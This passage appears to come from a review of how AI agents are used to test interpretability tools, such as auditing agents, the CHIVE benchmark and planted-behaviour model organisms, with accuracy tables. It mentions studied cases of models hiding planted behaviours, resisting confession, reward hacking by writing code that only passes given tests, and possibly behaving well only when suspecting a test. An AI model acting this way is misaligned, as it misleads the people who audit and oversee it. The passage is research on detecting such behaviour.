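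Tools that read the model's internals were less successful overall, and the training method had a large effect on the results. For models trained on documents describing the behaviour, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the training against confession was weaker, but lowered it by three to four percentage points when that training was stronger. One tool, which steers the model towards honesty, lowered the success rate across all the models to 22.3%.

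Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, because some of these tools had produced relevant evidence when tested alone. They give three reasons for it:

- **The agent doesn't use the tool.** In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never called it. When it could choose how the model's reply began, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.
- **The tool distracts it.** Agents with summaries from another auditing program questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Models steered towards honesty confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.
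- **The evidence doesn't lead to the right idea.** One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming-contest formats, but the agent went on to ask generic coding questions.

The same problems could affect a proxy. An agent might receive a tree containing the tag rule and never open it, or read the rule but investigate blood pressure instead. An experimenter who saw only the final success rate would blame the tree. Recording whether the agent opened the proxy and whether it then mentioned the tag would help distinguish these failures. Researchers should also try more than one way of presenting a proxy before rejecting it.

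### Unexpected behaviour that nobody planted

CHIVE, which Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer*, released in August, starts with behaviour that language models already show. It works in four steps:

1. Software runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt.
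3. An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways. After each edit, the software collects 30 new responses and another language model counts how many show the behaviour.
4. A judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep the best-supported investigations.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to describe a short piece of code in which the call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 11. It gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 responses. Each investigation cost about $1.90.

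Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out claims in between. The false claims are plausible because they come from edits the investigator thought worth trying. The labels depend on measured changes, so a mistaken explanation from the investigator doesn't make them wrong.

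A second agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read the conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It did this both without tools and with up to five calls to one of three tools that read the model's internal activity. The tools were an activation oracle, which answers questions about that activity; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes it in words; and a sparse autoencoder, which lists features with short labels. The table shows AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma for three predicting agents.

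| Tool | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped, and two of them made Gemini perform clearly worse. The tools also didn't help Opus on a second target, Qwen3-8B. Changing the number of tool calls or having Claude Fable 5 work on the prompts and settings overnight made no real difference.

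The outputs rarely linked a cause to its effect. Karvonen and colleagues checked the natural-language descriptions for 479 true claims, and only three of the claims had a description that explicitly identified the edited feature as the cause of the behaviour. Vaguer hints were common, but adding them to a prediction based on the conversation alone raised AUC by only 0.001.

Some of the autoencoder's descriptions were misleading. In one case, Gemma was asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and it filled in the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus decided that changing the default would have no effect. Without the autoencoder, Opus had leaned towards the right answer because the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

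Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that doing well on this test isn't useful in itself, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. They present the test as a stand-in for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Nobody can check a tool's answers to those questions, but a tool that fails on easier, checkable ones deserves less trust on them.

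That argument holds only if the two kinds of question are alike, as the paper recognises. The test also covers only part of debugging. Each claim names both the behaviour and a possible cause, so the agent judges a suspicion and never has to come up with one. Supporters of these tools often say the tools are useful because they suggest causes.

Karvonen and colleagues tested that defence on four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour, and the models' first three guesses included the published cause at least 60% of the time. This suggests that a tool should have to beat guesses made without it. But there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes.

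CHIVE's result may not apply to proxies, which it didn't test. A tree with the rule "tagged patients are high-risk" explicitly links a feature to an output, which the three tools almost never did. The rule may still be wrong about the model, but an agent can test it by editing a record. CHIVE banned such edits because they would have revealed the answers, so its agents couldn't check a suspected link as a developer would.

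### Why planted and natural behaviours give different results

The kinds of tool that failed in CHIVE had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues think they helped there because narrow training leaves a trace that stands out. If a model has been trained to keep a secret word, a tool may pick up that word when the prompt doesn't contain it, and the word is then obviously out of place. In CHIVE, the cause was usually in the prompt, like the parameter names in the code, so the agent learned little from seeing it in a tool's output.

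How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily tools can detect it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They closely matched the strength of each quirk across most of the methods, but the success of four tools still varied greatly, and no method consistently made the quirks easiest to detect. When the team mixed the quirk into the model's original training, as might happen by accident, it was often harder for the tools to detect.

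Planting a behaviour can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that 80 of the released Pando models had lost some of their general ability to chat. They retrained models on the same rules with a gentler method and reran nine tools. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This is a correlation, and it doesn't show that the logit lens would have beaten the no-tool baseline. But Pando's poor result for that tool may partly reflect damage to the models.

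Planted behaviours can make a tool look more or less useful than it is, so researchers can't correct for this by discounting every result by the same amount. For the hospital model, they could mix the tag into ordinary training data and check that the faulty model is otherwise as accurate as the clean one. They could also plant the tag in several ways and see whether the same proxy does best each time.

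### Answers the agent already knows

A language model may also do well because of its prior knowledge of the subject. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) asked one to explain classifiers trained on three well-known datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending. The model had no explanation tools and couldn't run the classifiers, but in 74% of cases its explanations correctly predicted whether an edit would raise or lower a classifier's output, compared with 50% for guessing.

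Kim and colleagues then removed the most important feature from each classifier and retrained it. The language model's general knowledge stayed the same, but its score fell to 68% according to the paper's text, or 60% according to the results table. A high score on the original classifiers was therefore weak evidence that an explanation described those particular classifiers.

A language model might likewise call an "administrative tag" suspicious because of its name, as a nurse might, and get credit for reading the proxy. Experimenters can measure this with an agent that sees the field names but neither the predictions nor the proxy. They can also give the fields neutral names, or plant random rules as Pando does, though random rules are less like the faults a real model would learn. Once faults are published, the next generation of language models may learn the answers during training.

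### Comparing agents with people

Mills and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human readers on part of ALMANACS. Ten people each worked for 40 hours, predicting a model's answers to 375 questions from five topics. They saw the same examples and explanations as GPT-4. Overall, neither the people nor GPT-4 did clearly better with any explanation than without one.

That agreement is reassuring, but noisy measurements alone can keep both groups from showing a clear effect. On questions about hiring, two kinds of explanation seemed to help people, while GPT-4 did equally well without them. GPT-4 also predicted better than people on almost every topic. Mills and colleagues conclude that a test with GPT-4 is more likely to miss a benefit for people than to show one that doesn't exist, and they recommend such tests as a supplement to human studies.

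SimEvals shows the opposite risk, since the program found every data bug, while people given the same explanations were wrong a third of the time. An agent can therefore underestimate how much an explanation helps people because it needs less help than they do, or overestimate it because it can use details they miss. Researchers need some human results on the same task to tell which is happening.

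Explanations also affect people in ways unrelated to the information they contain. People corrected a bad apartment price estimate less when they could see the model's weights, and random highlights made them follow a classifier more often. A SimEvals program would show neither effect. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* gives cognitive biases as a reason why simulated users can't yet replace people. Placebo texts raised the confidence of Lukassen's simulated judges, so language models may have biases too, but these may differ from human ones.

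### When the agent is the user

If an agent will do the debugging, its performance is direct evidence of whether the proxy helps, even if people would perform differently. Sheshadri and colleagues expect investigator agents to help audit new models before release. An evaluation should use the agent that will do the work, or one much like it, because a different agent may ignore a tool or use it better. It should also let the agent edit inputs and run the model as often as it could when debugging in practice.

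Using an agent in place of a person changes what makes a good proxy. Designers keep proxies small so that people can read them, which often makes the proxies agree less with the model. An agent could work through a tree with hundreds of questions, so its proxy might not need to be so small. An agent could also query the model directly, so a fair test compares agents with and without the proxy, given the same time and budget.

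People may still have to approve the repair, and then they depend on the agent's report. Kim and colleagues had a language model explain the choices of programs playing a survival game. Predictions based on its first explanations were right 17% of the time. Accuracy rose only to 18% when the model reflected on its drafts, but to 46% when it tested individual claims by editing the game and rerunning the program. An automatic judge gave all three versions nearly perfect marks for fluency, so fluency didn't indicate accuracy. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the improved reports helped people understand the programs better.
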